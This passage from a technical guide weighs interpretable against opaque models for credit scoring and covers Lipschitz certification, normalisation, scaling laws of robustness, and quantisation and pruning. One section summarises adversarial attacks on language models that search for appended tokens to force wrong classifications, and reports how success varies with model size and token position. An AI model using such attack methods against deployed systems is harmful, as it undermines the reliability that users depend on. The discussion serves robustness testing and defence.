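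Comparisons that include tabular foundation models are less comfortable for Rudin's side. TabArena is a public benchmark of 51 datasets, which its maintainers chose from 1,053 candidates, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce a leaderboard of 99 entries. These are some of the scores on the 38 classification datasets:

| Model | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method |
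|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model, untuned) | 1845 | 9% |
| RealMLP (neural network, tuned) | 1395 | 19% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned) | 1375 | 20% |
| EBM (tuned) | 1268 | 23% |
| Linear model (tuned) | 1027 | 33% |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarise how often one method beats another. By the usual formula, LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 65% of datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 would beat it on more than 95%. The last column shows how far a method's error would have to fall, on average, to match the best method on each dataset. There the EBM is only about three points behind LightGBM, so boosted trees win often but usually by little. (The leaderboard also lists "ensembled" versions with higher ratings. An average of the probabilities from several additive models is no longer one sum of curves, so those ratings are a poorer guide for a bank that wants a readable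 score.)

Cheng and colleagues work for a company and are promoting their own model, but their figures for other models look sound. They rate TabPFN-3.5 at 1859 over all 51 datasets, close to the 1866 in its developers' own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). The foundation models' lead is recent. In *TabArena* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, tuned and ensembled LightGBM was rated 1532, ahead of the foundation model TabPFNv2 at 1414.

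The lead may also be smaller in practice. Cheng and colleagues report results on BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets that includes tests on later time periods and new groups, which are closer to what a lender faces. TabPFN-3.5's classification lead over tuned LightGBM is 264 points there, compared with 471 on TabArena. This comparison is rough because the datasets and competitors differ, and the BeyondArena results include no EBMs.

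*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. It measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. TabPFN-3 reached 0.764 and CatBoost, the best conventional method, 0.750, which means TabPFN-3 ranked 14 more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly. When the researchers cut the samples to 750 loans, the gap widened, with TabPFN-3 scoring 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673.

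TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression estimated it almost exactly. A bank that refuses applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 20% would lend to some people it meant to refuse, unless it recalibrated TabPFN-3's estimates using standard methods. The study included no GAM or EBM, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by using the most capable directly interpretable model.

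Additive models lose the most accuracy where facts matter in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. Long employment might offset high debts only for people with a clean payment record, and three separate curves can't express that. This seems to happen less often than one might expect. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), a model whose curves could change with the other facts beat a plain GAM on three of ten classification datasets and tied it on the other seven. The bank should fit an EBM and a boosted-tree model to its own loans, test both on later loans, and treat the difference in accuracy as what it would give up for a readable model.

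### Many models that do equally well

That test will often end in a near tie. Models that are almost as accurate as the best one form the *Rashomon set*, named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $L(f)$ is a model's average error, $f^*$ the best model and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance, the set contains every model $f$ with $L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon$. When outcomes are noisy, as defaults are, the set can contain very different models.

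This supports Rudin's advice, since a large and varied set of models is more likely, though not certain, to include a simple one. A developer who has looked for a readable model and found none can defend an opaque one far better than a developer who never looked.

The set also makes explanations less stable than they look. Suppose the bank's logistic formula and its EBM are equally accurate overall, and the bank would refuse Keller under either, with estimates of 29% and 40%. Cutting her debts to 30% of her income would get her the loan under the formula but not under the EBM. Each explanation is faithful to its model, but neither shows how likely she really is to repay. Since the models are equally accurate, the bank has to choose between them on other grounds and record those grounds: whether the curves make sense to lenders, how few facts the model needs, or how little the estimates move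 when the bank retrains it. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) raises the same problem within a single family, because GAMs with similar accuracy can have curves that look quite different and are not equally easy for a given user to read.

### When a readable model stops being readable

A model of an interpretable type can still be too big to follow. The ICO warns that the interpretability of regression models and decision trees depends on the number of input features. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of six because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A tree of depth six can still have up to 64 leaves.

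A model's interpretability depends on its inputs as much as its formula. One of the datasets in the study by Baesens and colleagues has 2,986 features. When a dataset kept more than 99 features, they replaced them with at most 99 "principal components", each a weighted combination of the original features. A logistic regression on those components has a simple formula, but a loan officer could not turn "component 14 was too high" into a reason for refusing a loan.

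Pair terms can make EBMs hard to read. To capture how two facts combine, the software can add a surface for the pair, which the bank views as a heat map. With 3 facts there are 3 possible pairs, and with 30 there are 435. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces from EBMs and similar models are in practice so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or compare them with what they know of the field. His alternative restricts each surface to a single smooth hump. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as those with free-form pairs, though six datasets is a small test.

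To test whether the model is readable, the bank can give a loan officer the printed curves and 20 applications, change one fact in each application, and ask her which way the estimate will move and roughly how far. If she is often wrong, the bank should treat the model as opaque, whatever its type.

### Images

A single pixel has no meaning that a person could weigh, so additive curves are useless for a photograph or a scan. Researchers have tried instead to build a readable step into a neural network. In a *concept-bottleneck model*, the network first scores a list of concepts that people have chosen, and a small formula then turns the scores into a decision. For a knee X-ray the concepts might be "bone spur" and "narrowed joint", and the decision a grade of arthritis. A doctor who sees no bone spur can set that score to zero and watch the grade change. (Some language models built to be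 interpretable use a similar step.)

The known failure of these models is *leakage*, in which the concept scores carry information besides the concept. Because each score has many decimal places, training that rewards correct grades can encode other information in them. Among knees with a clear bone spur, for instance, scores near 0.92 might mark older patients and scores near 0.97 younger ones. The formula would then appear to grade by bone spurs while partly grading by age. Developers can train the concept scores separately from the grades, which removes the incentive for leakage but doesn't always prevent it. They can also round every score to yes or no and refit the formula. A sharp fall in accuracy suggests leakage, although some of the fall may occur because rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about the concept.

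A *prototype model* compares patches of a new image with patches of training images and adds up the similarities. It explains its output by showing the pairs of patches it scored as similar. However, the network computes these scores from its own internal numbers, so they may not reflect the similarity a person sees. Two patches that both show a bone spur may score as similar because both scans came from the same machine. A doctor looking at the pair would see two bone spurs and have no reason to suspect that the machine caused the match.

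## Choosing the layers of a neural network

If the bank decides that a neural network predicts better than an additive model by enough to justify the extra checking, it still has to choose the network's layers. The layers affect how much a small change in the input can alter the output, and whether the developer can prove a limit on that effect. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, so it mainly helps the bank decide what to test on its own loan applications.

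### A guarantee from one number

Suppose a network gives each possible class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Its *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert_2 \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, where $F(x)$ is the list of scores and the bars stand for Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). If $L$ is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the scores by at most 0.2.

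The *margin* $M$ is the gap between the highest score and the next. When somebody changes the input by $\delta$, the scores move by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$ in total. This does the most damage if it lowers the winner and raises one rival by equal amounts, $L\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt2$ each, which narrows the gap by $\sqrt2\,L\lVert\delta\rVert$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

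$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius. With a margin of 1.2 and $L = 1$, it is 0.85. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the developer knows $L$, computing this radius takes a single run of the network, because that run produces the margin.

Developers of ordinary networks seldom know the Lipschitz constant $L$. For one layer of weights, $L$ is the *spectral norm*, the most that the weight matrix can stretch any vector. Setting negative values to zero never increases the distance between two vectors, so multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives an upper limit on $L$ for the whole network. For ten layers with a norm of 1.5, the limit is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which reduces the radius from 0.85 to 0.015.

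The true radius may be far larger than 0.015, but a developer who knows only the product of the layers' norms can't claim more. The product overstates how much the network stretches its input unless every layer stretches most in exactly the direction that the previous layer stretched most. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two numbers by 1.5 and halve the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 1.5, so the product is 2.25, but together they shrink both numbers to 75% of their size.

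The bank's small network has one output, so the $\sqrt2$ disappears and the margin is the distance between an applicant's log-odds and the refusal limit of −1.39. Suppose the bank divides each input by its standard deviation (its typical spread) and the norms of the two layers multiply to 3. The network puts Keller at 17%, or log-odds of −1.59, which is 0.20 below the limit. No change to her scaled inputs smaller than 0.066 can get her refused. If debt ratios have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this covers an error of 1.3 points in hers, so a clerk's one-point slip could not get her refused. With three inputs, the bank could also just try the likely slips. The certificate is much more useful for a photograph with thousands of inputs, where nobody can do that.

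Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network wrongly approves someone, the certificate guarantees that it will also approve everyone very similar to that person. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test cases for which the prediction is both correct and certified at a stated radius.

### Networks built with a constant of one

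A developer can make the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants a useful bound by giving every layer a constant of at most 1, because the whole network's constant is then at most 1 too. The simplest way is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. However, such a layer can still shrink its input in most directions, and the margins may almost vanish after many layers.

Researchers therefore favour orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to get them. A penalty during training can push the weights towards orthogonality, but in practice they only come close, so the strict guarantee is lost. The software can instead calculate the weights from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or choose training steps that lead from one orthogonal matrix to another.

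Training must also reward large margins. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and typical margins of 0.01 would have a certified radius of only 0.007. But a large margin in an ordinary network is not evidence of robustness, because the scores may vary so sharply that a tiny change to the input eliminates the margin.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best certified results so far. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, its network with 256 million parameters classified 85.0% of images correctly and certified 73.2% at a radius of 36/255. That radius is small. An attacker who spread the change evenly across an image's 3,072 numbers could move each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. At three times the radius, certified accuracy was 43.3%.

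*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) reports that an ordinary network with 3.4 million parameters reached 95.6% accuracy on the same benchmark. The guarantee thus lowered accuracy by about ten points, though the two teams trained their networks differently. Hu and colleagues cut the difference to about three points by adding synthetic training images and doubling the network to 512 million parameters. That version had an accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7%.

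A wider guarantee lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Hu and colleagues trained networks of two billion parameters for two radii. The network for a radius of 36/255 had an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%, while the one for a radius of 1 had 41.0% and 22.4%. A developer should therefore choose the radius based on which changes matter in use, rather than take the widest one available.

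### Batch normalisation

Many deep networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which make training steadier. During training, the computer processes examples in batches. For each number that a layer calculates (a feature), batch normalisation subtracts the batch's average and divides by the spread across the batch. If a feature hardly varies, dividing by its tiny spread magnifies small differences. Suppose its values for two examples are 0.001 and −0.001. Dividing by the square root of the sum of their squares turns them into 0.71 and −0.71, so the difference between them grows from 0.002 to 1.4.

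In a network with normalization layers, limiting the weights does not necessarily limit how much the output can change when the input changes. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand et al., 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant, which measures this sensitivity, can grow exponentially with depth even when every weight matrix is orthogonal and the network has no activation functions.

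Their construction uses two almost identical batches, each with two features in the simplest case. In one batch the features are exact copies of each other, and in the other they are near-copies. Each layer mixes the features with a rotation and then normalises them. The researchers show that they can choose the rotations so that every layer makes the near-copies more distinct by at least a fixed factor, until they are clearly separate. The exact copies never separate, because no mixing or rescaling can make two independent features out of one. The final outputs therefore differ by at least a fixed amount, however close the batches were initially. If each layer doubled the difference, twenty layers would turn one millionth into about one.

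The proof also holds with mean subtraction and with an activation that sets negative values to zero. Soleymani and colleagues also construct a classifier that classifies an input with a comfortable margin but changes its answer when that input is altered by an exponentially small amount.

Such inputs seem to be rare. In the researchers' simulations, the difference between the constructed pairs grew exponentially with depth, while the median and 95th percentile differences for random pairs of nearby inputs stayed almost flat. Random noise would therefore rarely reveal the problem, but a deliberate attacker might find it.

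Soleymani and colleagues also tested trained image classifiers with different patterns of noise, all of equal strength. Noise that stayed within the patterns already present in an image did less harm than noise on single pixels, rows or columns. They take this as support for their theory, but the support is fairly weak because the theorem is about features that duplicate each other across a batch, not patterns within one image. Row and column noise was also harmful even though, by the researchers' own measures, it often added no complexity to the image. Their comparison of matched networks with and without batch normalisation is more useful to a developer. Networks with batch normalisation often kept their accuracy under weak noise and then lost it abruptly as the noise increased, while those without it tended to decline gradually.

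The theorem does not cover the usual way of running a finished network. At inference, the software normally uses averages and spreads frozen after training, so that Keller's estimate does not depend on who else applied that day. Each normalisation layer then multiplies a feature by a fixed number, whereas the proof relies on a divisor that changes with the input. Soleymani and colleagues do not discuss this case. The constant can still be large, because a frozen spread of 0.5 doubles the feature, and ten such layers could multiply a change by up to 1,024. But the developer can read these factors off the finished network and include them when multiplying the layers' constants.

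Freezing isn't an option for most language models because they normalise the numbers within each token as they process it. Brau and colleagues note that in layer normalisation, the best-known method of this kind, the amplification grows without limit as a token's numbers become more alike.

### The bend in the activation function

A layer applies its activation function to each weighted sum before passing it on. The bank's network uses ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and so has a sharp corner there. Other activation functions bend gradually. The largest value of the second derivative measures how sharp the bend is, and for ReLU it is infinite.

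Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied this number in three families of functions. One of them is

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}$$

whose second derivative is largest at zero, where it equals $\alpha/2$. The researchers put the functions into image classifiers, used adversarial training, and then attacked the results with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The attacks could change each brightness value by up to 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose with the maximum second derivative, peaked when it was between about 4 and 10, and then fell. The peak was in the same range for two datasets, two architectures and three methods of adversarial training.

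With a maximum of 7, the function above gave 54.8% accuracy under attack and 87.2% without one. ReLU gave 51.4% and 85.2%. GELU, a common smooth function with a maximum of 0.8, gave 51.7% and 84.9%.

The researchers trained only one network for each setting, so small differences could be chance. The overall pattern is less likely to be chance, because the three families followed nearly the same curve up to a value of about 15. The commonly used activation functions fit the pattern less well. ELU has a maximum of 1.0, slightly higher than GELU's, but reached only 43.1% under attack, so the rest of the function's shape must matter too.

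Yu and colleagues think that too much or too little bend makes the training error rise more steeply when the weights shift, and that this harms robustness. They measured that steepness only in networks without adversarial training, so their explanation is less certain than the pattern it explains.

The range of 4 to 10 also depends on the scale of the weights. In a plain network, a developer can multiply the weights and constant feeding a unit by $\alpha$, divide the weights leading out of it by $\alpha$, and reproduce the results using the function with $\alpha = 1$. The same networks are therefore possible whatever the bend, but the bend affects which ones training tends to find. A training recipe that penalises large weights more heavily could well have a different best range. Valentim and colleagues report a similar argument by Huang and others, who found that the benefit of an activation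 function depends on such training choices.

### Depth, width and attention

Image networks usually have several *stages*, each working on a coarser version of the image than the one before. According to Valentim and colleagues, Huang and others found that making the last stage shallower and narrower can improve robustness in wide residual networks, a common design in which each block's input is added to its output. Valentim and colleagues object that such studies mostly cover this family and only adversarially trained networks, which makes it hard to tell what the architecture contributes by itself.

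Hu and colleagues compared networks of different depths, each with one billion parameters. On 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 28.6% with 8 layers, 30.0% with 32 and 28.9% with 128, so the balance between depth and width made little difference for this design. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, but also made the network much bigger.

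The choice between convolution and attention matters more for certificates. A *convolution* applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. These weights are fixed after training, so the layer can amplify a change in its input only by a limited factor. Attention has no such limit, because the weight it gives each token depends on the tokens themselves.

For example, an attention layer might receive three tokens that are single numbers, $s$, $t$ and $-t$, and have all its own weights set to 1. The layer calculates the output for the first token by multiplying $s$ by each of the three numbers, converting the results into shares that add up to 1, and averaging the three numbers weighted by those shares. When $s$ is zero, the shares are equal and the output is zero. Raising $s$ slightly moves some of the share from $-t$ to $t$. At $s = 0$, the output changes $(1 + 2t^2)/3$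 times as fast as $s$, which is 67 times as fast when $t$ is 10 and 6,667 times as fast when $t$ is 100. Since $t$ can be any size, no single $L$ works for all inputs, although one exists if the developer can guarantee that the inputs stay within a fixed range.

Researchers have built versions of attention that limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input. One replaces the dot product with a squared distance, but its limit gets weaker as the text gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

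Hu and colleagues avoid both kinds of layer. Their network moves some of the numbers at each position to neighbouring positions and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. They prove that a convolution on a single channel of an image, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign.

The missing limit does not show that attention makes models easier to fool. Testing this would require comparing the two kinds of layer using the same data and training. A certificate of this type would be of limited use for a language model anyway, because two phrasings of the same request may have numerical representations that are far apart, outside any radius the developer could certify. Tests with paraphrases are therefore more relevant.

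### Effects of the layers and effects of the training

Valentim and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of architecture. Their program started from an existing network, altered its layers and connections at random, trained each new version in the ordinary way, and kept the versions that did best both on normal images and under a simple attack. The attack changes every brightness value once, by up to 8/255, in the direction that increases the error.

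After longer training, the winning network withstood this attack on 47.9% of the images that it normally classified correctly, compared with 39.7% for the original network. But when the researchers used an attack that takes twenty smaller steps, the figures fell to 0.1% and zero, respectively. An architecture can resist a weak attack without being robust, so developers should use strong attacks to choose between architectures.

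Adversarial training raised those two figures to 44.7% for the new network and 50.8% for the original, which reversed their order. The order reversed again when the researchers limited the attack by Euclidean distance instead of by the change to each value. The new network then scored 72.8% and the original 64.5%. Training therefore made a difference of more than forty points under the original type of attack, while the choice between these architectures made a difference of six to eight, in a direction that depended on the attack. (The new network is also eight times as large, and the researchers suspect that their training settings suited the smaller one better.)

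Most of the apparent advantage of one layer type over another in certified accuracy also seems to have come from differences in data, training and size. Hu and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results for five older types of layer with a constant of 1. Without synthetic images, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 61.4% to 70.6%. With synthetic images and networks of more similar size, it ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. One type improved by twelve points even though its network shrank from 236 million parameters to 83 million.

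If the bank wants to attribute an improvement to a particular layer, it should change only that layer, tune the learning rate separately for each version, train each version several times from different random starting values, and attack all the trained networks in the same way.

| Component | Effect | Strength of evidence | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with a constant of 1 | A guaranteed radius for each input, at some cost in accuracy | Proof of the guarantee; the cost measured on image benchmarks | How the software enforces the limit; scaling of inputs; certified accuracy at each radius |
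| Batch normalisation | Worst-case sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth | Proof for a batch's own statistics, not for frozen ones; noise tests give only partial support | Whether the statistics are frozen at inference; the resulting factors |
| Activation function | Best accuracy under attack at a maximum second derivative of about 4 to 10 | One study of small images, with one network per setting | The function and its settings; the penalty on large weights; any normalisation before it |
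| Depth and width of each stage | A smaller last stage may help; little effect at a fixed total size | Adversarially trained residual networks; one certified design | Number and width of layers in each stage; alternatives tried |
| Dot-product attention | No limit on sensitivity that holds for all inputs | Proof; does not settle how attention fares against real attacks | Type of attention; any limit on its inputs; results with paraphrases |
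| Training recipe | Often a larger effect than the choice of layers | Several comparisons, mostly on CIFAR-10 | Data, including synthetic data; attacks used in training and testing; number of runs and their spread |

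## Setting model size, numerical precision and sampling

After choosing the layers, a developer decides how many parameters the model has, how many bits to use for each number, and how the software runs the finished model. The bank's network has only 21 parameters, so there is little to decide. But suppose the bank also uses a language model with billions of parameters to summarise applicants' bank statements for its loan officers. Each of these decisions can then change what an officer reads about Keller.

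### A lower limit on sensitivity

A small model can't fit noisy data closely without becoming sensitive to small changes in its inputs, as Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved for a broad class of models. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters closely fits $n$ noisy examples, each made up of $d$ numbers. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which it can multiply a change in the input) then satisfies

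$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the sign means "at least, up to constant and logarithmic factors". MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. For a model with one million parameters, the limit is about 7. For a model with 60,000 parameters, one per image, it is 28. Getting it down to 1 takes about 47 million parameters.

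The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$, and $n$ random points in $d$ dimensions, each labelled 1 or −1 at random. When $d$ is large, a function that changes slowly has almost the same value at nearly all points, so it can seldom output 1 at some of them and −1 at others. The chance that it matches every label is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them matches every label is at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law, $L \ge \sqrt{nd/p}$.

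The law depends on several assumptions. The inputs must have the property just used, called *isoperimetry*, that slowly changing functions are nearly constant on them. Points spread evenly over a sphere have it, and the law also covers mixtures of distributions that each have it. The parameters can't be astronomically large, because Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. The outcomes must also be partly random, and the model must have memorised some of this noise, so that it fits the training examples more closely than anyone could predict new ones.

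Loan defaults are noisy, since two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes. A network with a million parameters could memorise this noise across thousands of borrowers, but the bank's network can't with only 21, so the law sets no limit on its sensitivity. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer might avoid such a limit by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. The bank can approximate this by stopping when the error on held-out loans stops falling.

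In "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry", Bubeck and Sellke call their application of the law to real images "highly speculative". The pixels of a digit are far from independent, so they guess that MNIST behaves as if it had 15 to 150 dimensions, which gives a requirement of one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. The prediction roughly matches these results, although the choice of dimension gave Bubeck and Sellke a lot of freedom. For ImageNet, they predict a requirement of 10 to 100 billion parameters.

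Later papers relax the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution of inputs within a bounded space, but its limit is only of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. For MNIST and a million parameters that is 0.24, which rules out very little. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the restriction on the size of the weights for networks with one middle layer and activations such as ReLU. Its result is weaker by a logarithmic factor and covers only idealised inputs, such as points on a sphere.

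The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure of robustness for classifiers, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes it ten times larger without changing any prediction. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore use the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the model would classify differently. They prove that a classifier needs on the order of $nd$ parameters to fit noisy data while keeping this distance large. They also trained networks with between 128 and 2,048 units per layer until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. The distance grew with width and then levelled off. On CIFAR-10, their plain networks classified only about half of new images correctly, so these networks were not accurate enough for practical use.

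A smooth model that has memorised noise will still do worse on new data than on its training data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model fits its training data perfectly, its squared error under attack is higher on new data than on the training data by at least $\sigma^2 - L^2\rho^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant and $\rho$ is the size of the attack. With a variance of 0.25, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and attacks of size 0.1, the difference is at least 0.24. The bank should therefore measure robustness on loans that it didn't use for training.

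### Larger models under attack

The law gives a minimum model size for robustness under its assumptions. A model above that size may still not be robust, so developers need to measure its robustness.

Larger image classifiers are more robust to adversarial attacks, but robustness improves slowly with size. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) fitted curves to results from networks of 6 to 316 million parameters, trained on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The paper's best network, trained on 300 million images, kept 74% accuracy when an attack could change each brightness value by up to 8/255.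 The curves level off at about 90% accuracy, and the paper estimated that reaching that level would take 25,000 of the fastest processors about 3,000 years.

In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had changed some pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. Developers who report accuracy under attack should therefore check a sample of the failures. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that, with good synthetic data, the best use of extra computation is to increase model size and the amount of data at about the same rate. Following such rules, they beat the previous record by one point with a network a third of the size and the same training budget.

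*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 existing vision models on random noise, masks, corrupted images and changes of style. These tests resemble accidents more than attacks by someone who knows the weights. On average, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4% lower failure rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a 3.2% lower rate. Some models trained on carefully selected images outperformed others trained on far more images, so a developer can't predict robustness from model size or dataset size alone.

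Results for language models are much less consistent. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify texts. They attacked each model with a program that uses its weights to search for ten tokens that cause a wrong answer when added to the end of a text. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

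Adversarial training had a larger and steadier effect. Five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. They were also more robust when the attacker put the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. Attackers had the advantage at a given model size, because when the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, an attacker could regain the earlier success rate with less than double the effort. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it might eventually reverse.

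Studies from 2026 mostly find that model size alone is an unreliable guide to robustness. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs. Between the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), the computation needed for a successful attack rose twentyfold for one method and 2.8-fold for another, while the success rates stayed similar. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which score the quality of other models' answers. The one with three billion parameters was generally harder to fool than those with one and eight billion.

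*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues the opposite, based on tests of 21 language models. Each model had to learn a task from examples in a prompt that the researchers had tampered with. Models that scored below 70% on clean prompts had almost no robustness. This explains part of the trend with size, since a model that can't do the task has little performance to preserve. Even in these tests, a model with three billion parameters tolerated slightly more tampering than one with seven billion.

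A bank choosing between two sizes of language model should test both with the same attack method and computing budget, and should not assume from the parameter counts that either is more robust.

### Fewer bits and fewer weights

*Quantisation* rounds a model's numbers so that each takes fewer bits. Developers commonly release language models with 16 bits per weight. To fit the model on cheaper hardware, others then round the weights to 8 bits or to 4, which can represent only 16 distinct values.

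Nobody would compress the bank's logistic formula, which has four numbers, but it shows what rounding does. Suppose the bank allows fifteen evenly spaced values from −5 to 5, which are 0.714 apart. The weight of 5 for debts stays as it is. The constant of −4 becomes −4.29, the 0.8 for each missed payment becomes 0.71, and the −0.1 for each year in the job becomes zero. For three applicants whose debts take 40% of their income, the results are:

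| Applicant | Original formula | Rounded formula |
|---|---|---|
| Keller: one missed payment, five years in the job | 15%, lend | 17%, lend |
| Two missed payments, ten years in the job | 19.8%, lend | 30%, refuse |
| One missed payment, new job | 23%, refuse | 17%, lend |

Each version approves two of the three, but they differ on which two. Real software does less damage because it sets the spacing separately for each small group of weights, so one large weight reduces precision only for the other weights in its group.

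Rounding can also harm calibration without affecting the ranking of applicants. If the bank rounded only the constant, everyone's log-odds would fall by 0.29. The order would stay the same, but Keller's estimate would drop from 15% to 12%, and the bank would underestimate how many borrowers default. AUC would not change because it measures only ranking, so the bank has to check calibration separately.

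*Pruning* removes parts of a model. The simplest method sets the smallest weights to zero, while others delete whole units or layers. In the formula, the simplest method would delete the −0.1, the smallest weight. Yet for someone with thirty years in the same job, that weight lowers the log-odds by 3, more than debts at 40% of income raise them. The weight is small only because years are larger numbers than debt ratios. A developer who prunes by size should first put the inputs on a common scale and, after pruning, check which facts the model still uses.

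Many quantisation methods run sample texts through the model to find which rounding errors matter most. Developers call these texts "calibration data", although they are unrelated to the calibration of probabilities. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) adds a penalty for bias to GPTQ, a common quantisation method. The bias scores changed when the sample texts came from a different dataset, but changed little with a new sample from the same dataset. Developers should therefore note the dataset in the model's records.

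Quantisation has erratic effects on how a model treats different groups of people. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much more often a model gives a favourable answer to one group than to another. For an uncompressed Llama model the gap was 6.1. GPTQ with 8 bits raised it to 13.8, and GPTQ with 4 bits reduced it to 0.2. With another method, AWQ, a Qwen model's gap went from 2.0 to 7.0 at 8 bits, 1.0 at 4 bits and 8.0 at 3 bits. The paper concludes that quantisation harms fairness. Its tests on generated text support this, because stronger compression made unbiased answers rarer in every model. The gaps in favourable answers support it less well, because several of them shrank. The effect was below 2% when measured from the probabilities that the models gave to different answers instead of the text they wrote, so a bank that uses a model to generate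 text has to test that text.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) includes a test of how well models tell toxic comments from harmless ones. For Gemma-7B, a model from Google, the results depended heavily on the method:

| Version of Gemma-7B | AUC, all comments | AUC within identity groups |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.580 | 0.583 |
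| FP8 | 0.583 | 0.590 |
| GPTQ | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| SmoothQuant | 0.541 | 0.532 |
| AWQ | 0.523 | 0.524 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the model was already poor at this task before quantization. SmoothQuant is the only method here with a clearly larger loss within the identity groups (0.051) than overall (0.039). For AWQ and GPTQ the two losses were almost equal, so the drop in the overall score would have been a fair estimate of the loss within the groups.

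Theory also gives reason for caution. A network with $p$ weights of $b$ bits can represent at most $2^{bp}$ different functions. Von Berg and colleagues prove a law in which the limit on the average distance to a changed prediction grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so going from 16 bits to 4 halves the limit. This doesn't predict how much robustness a given model will lose, because the constants in the formula are unknown and most networks may be far from the limit. Training a small network to imitate a large one doesn't avoid such limits either, since Bubeck and Sellke show that their own law applies to the small network almost unchanged.

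### Equal accuracy, different decisions

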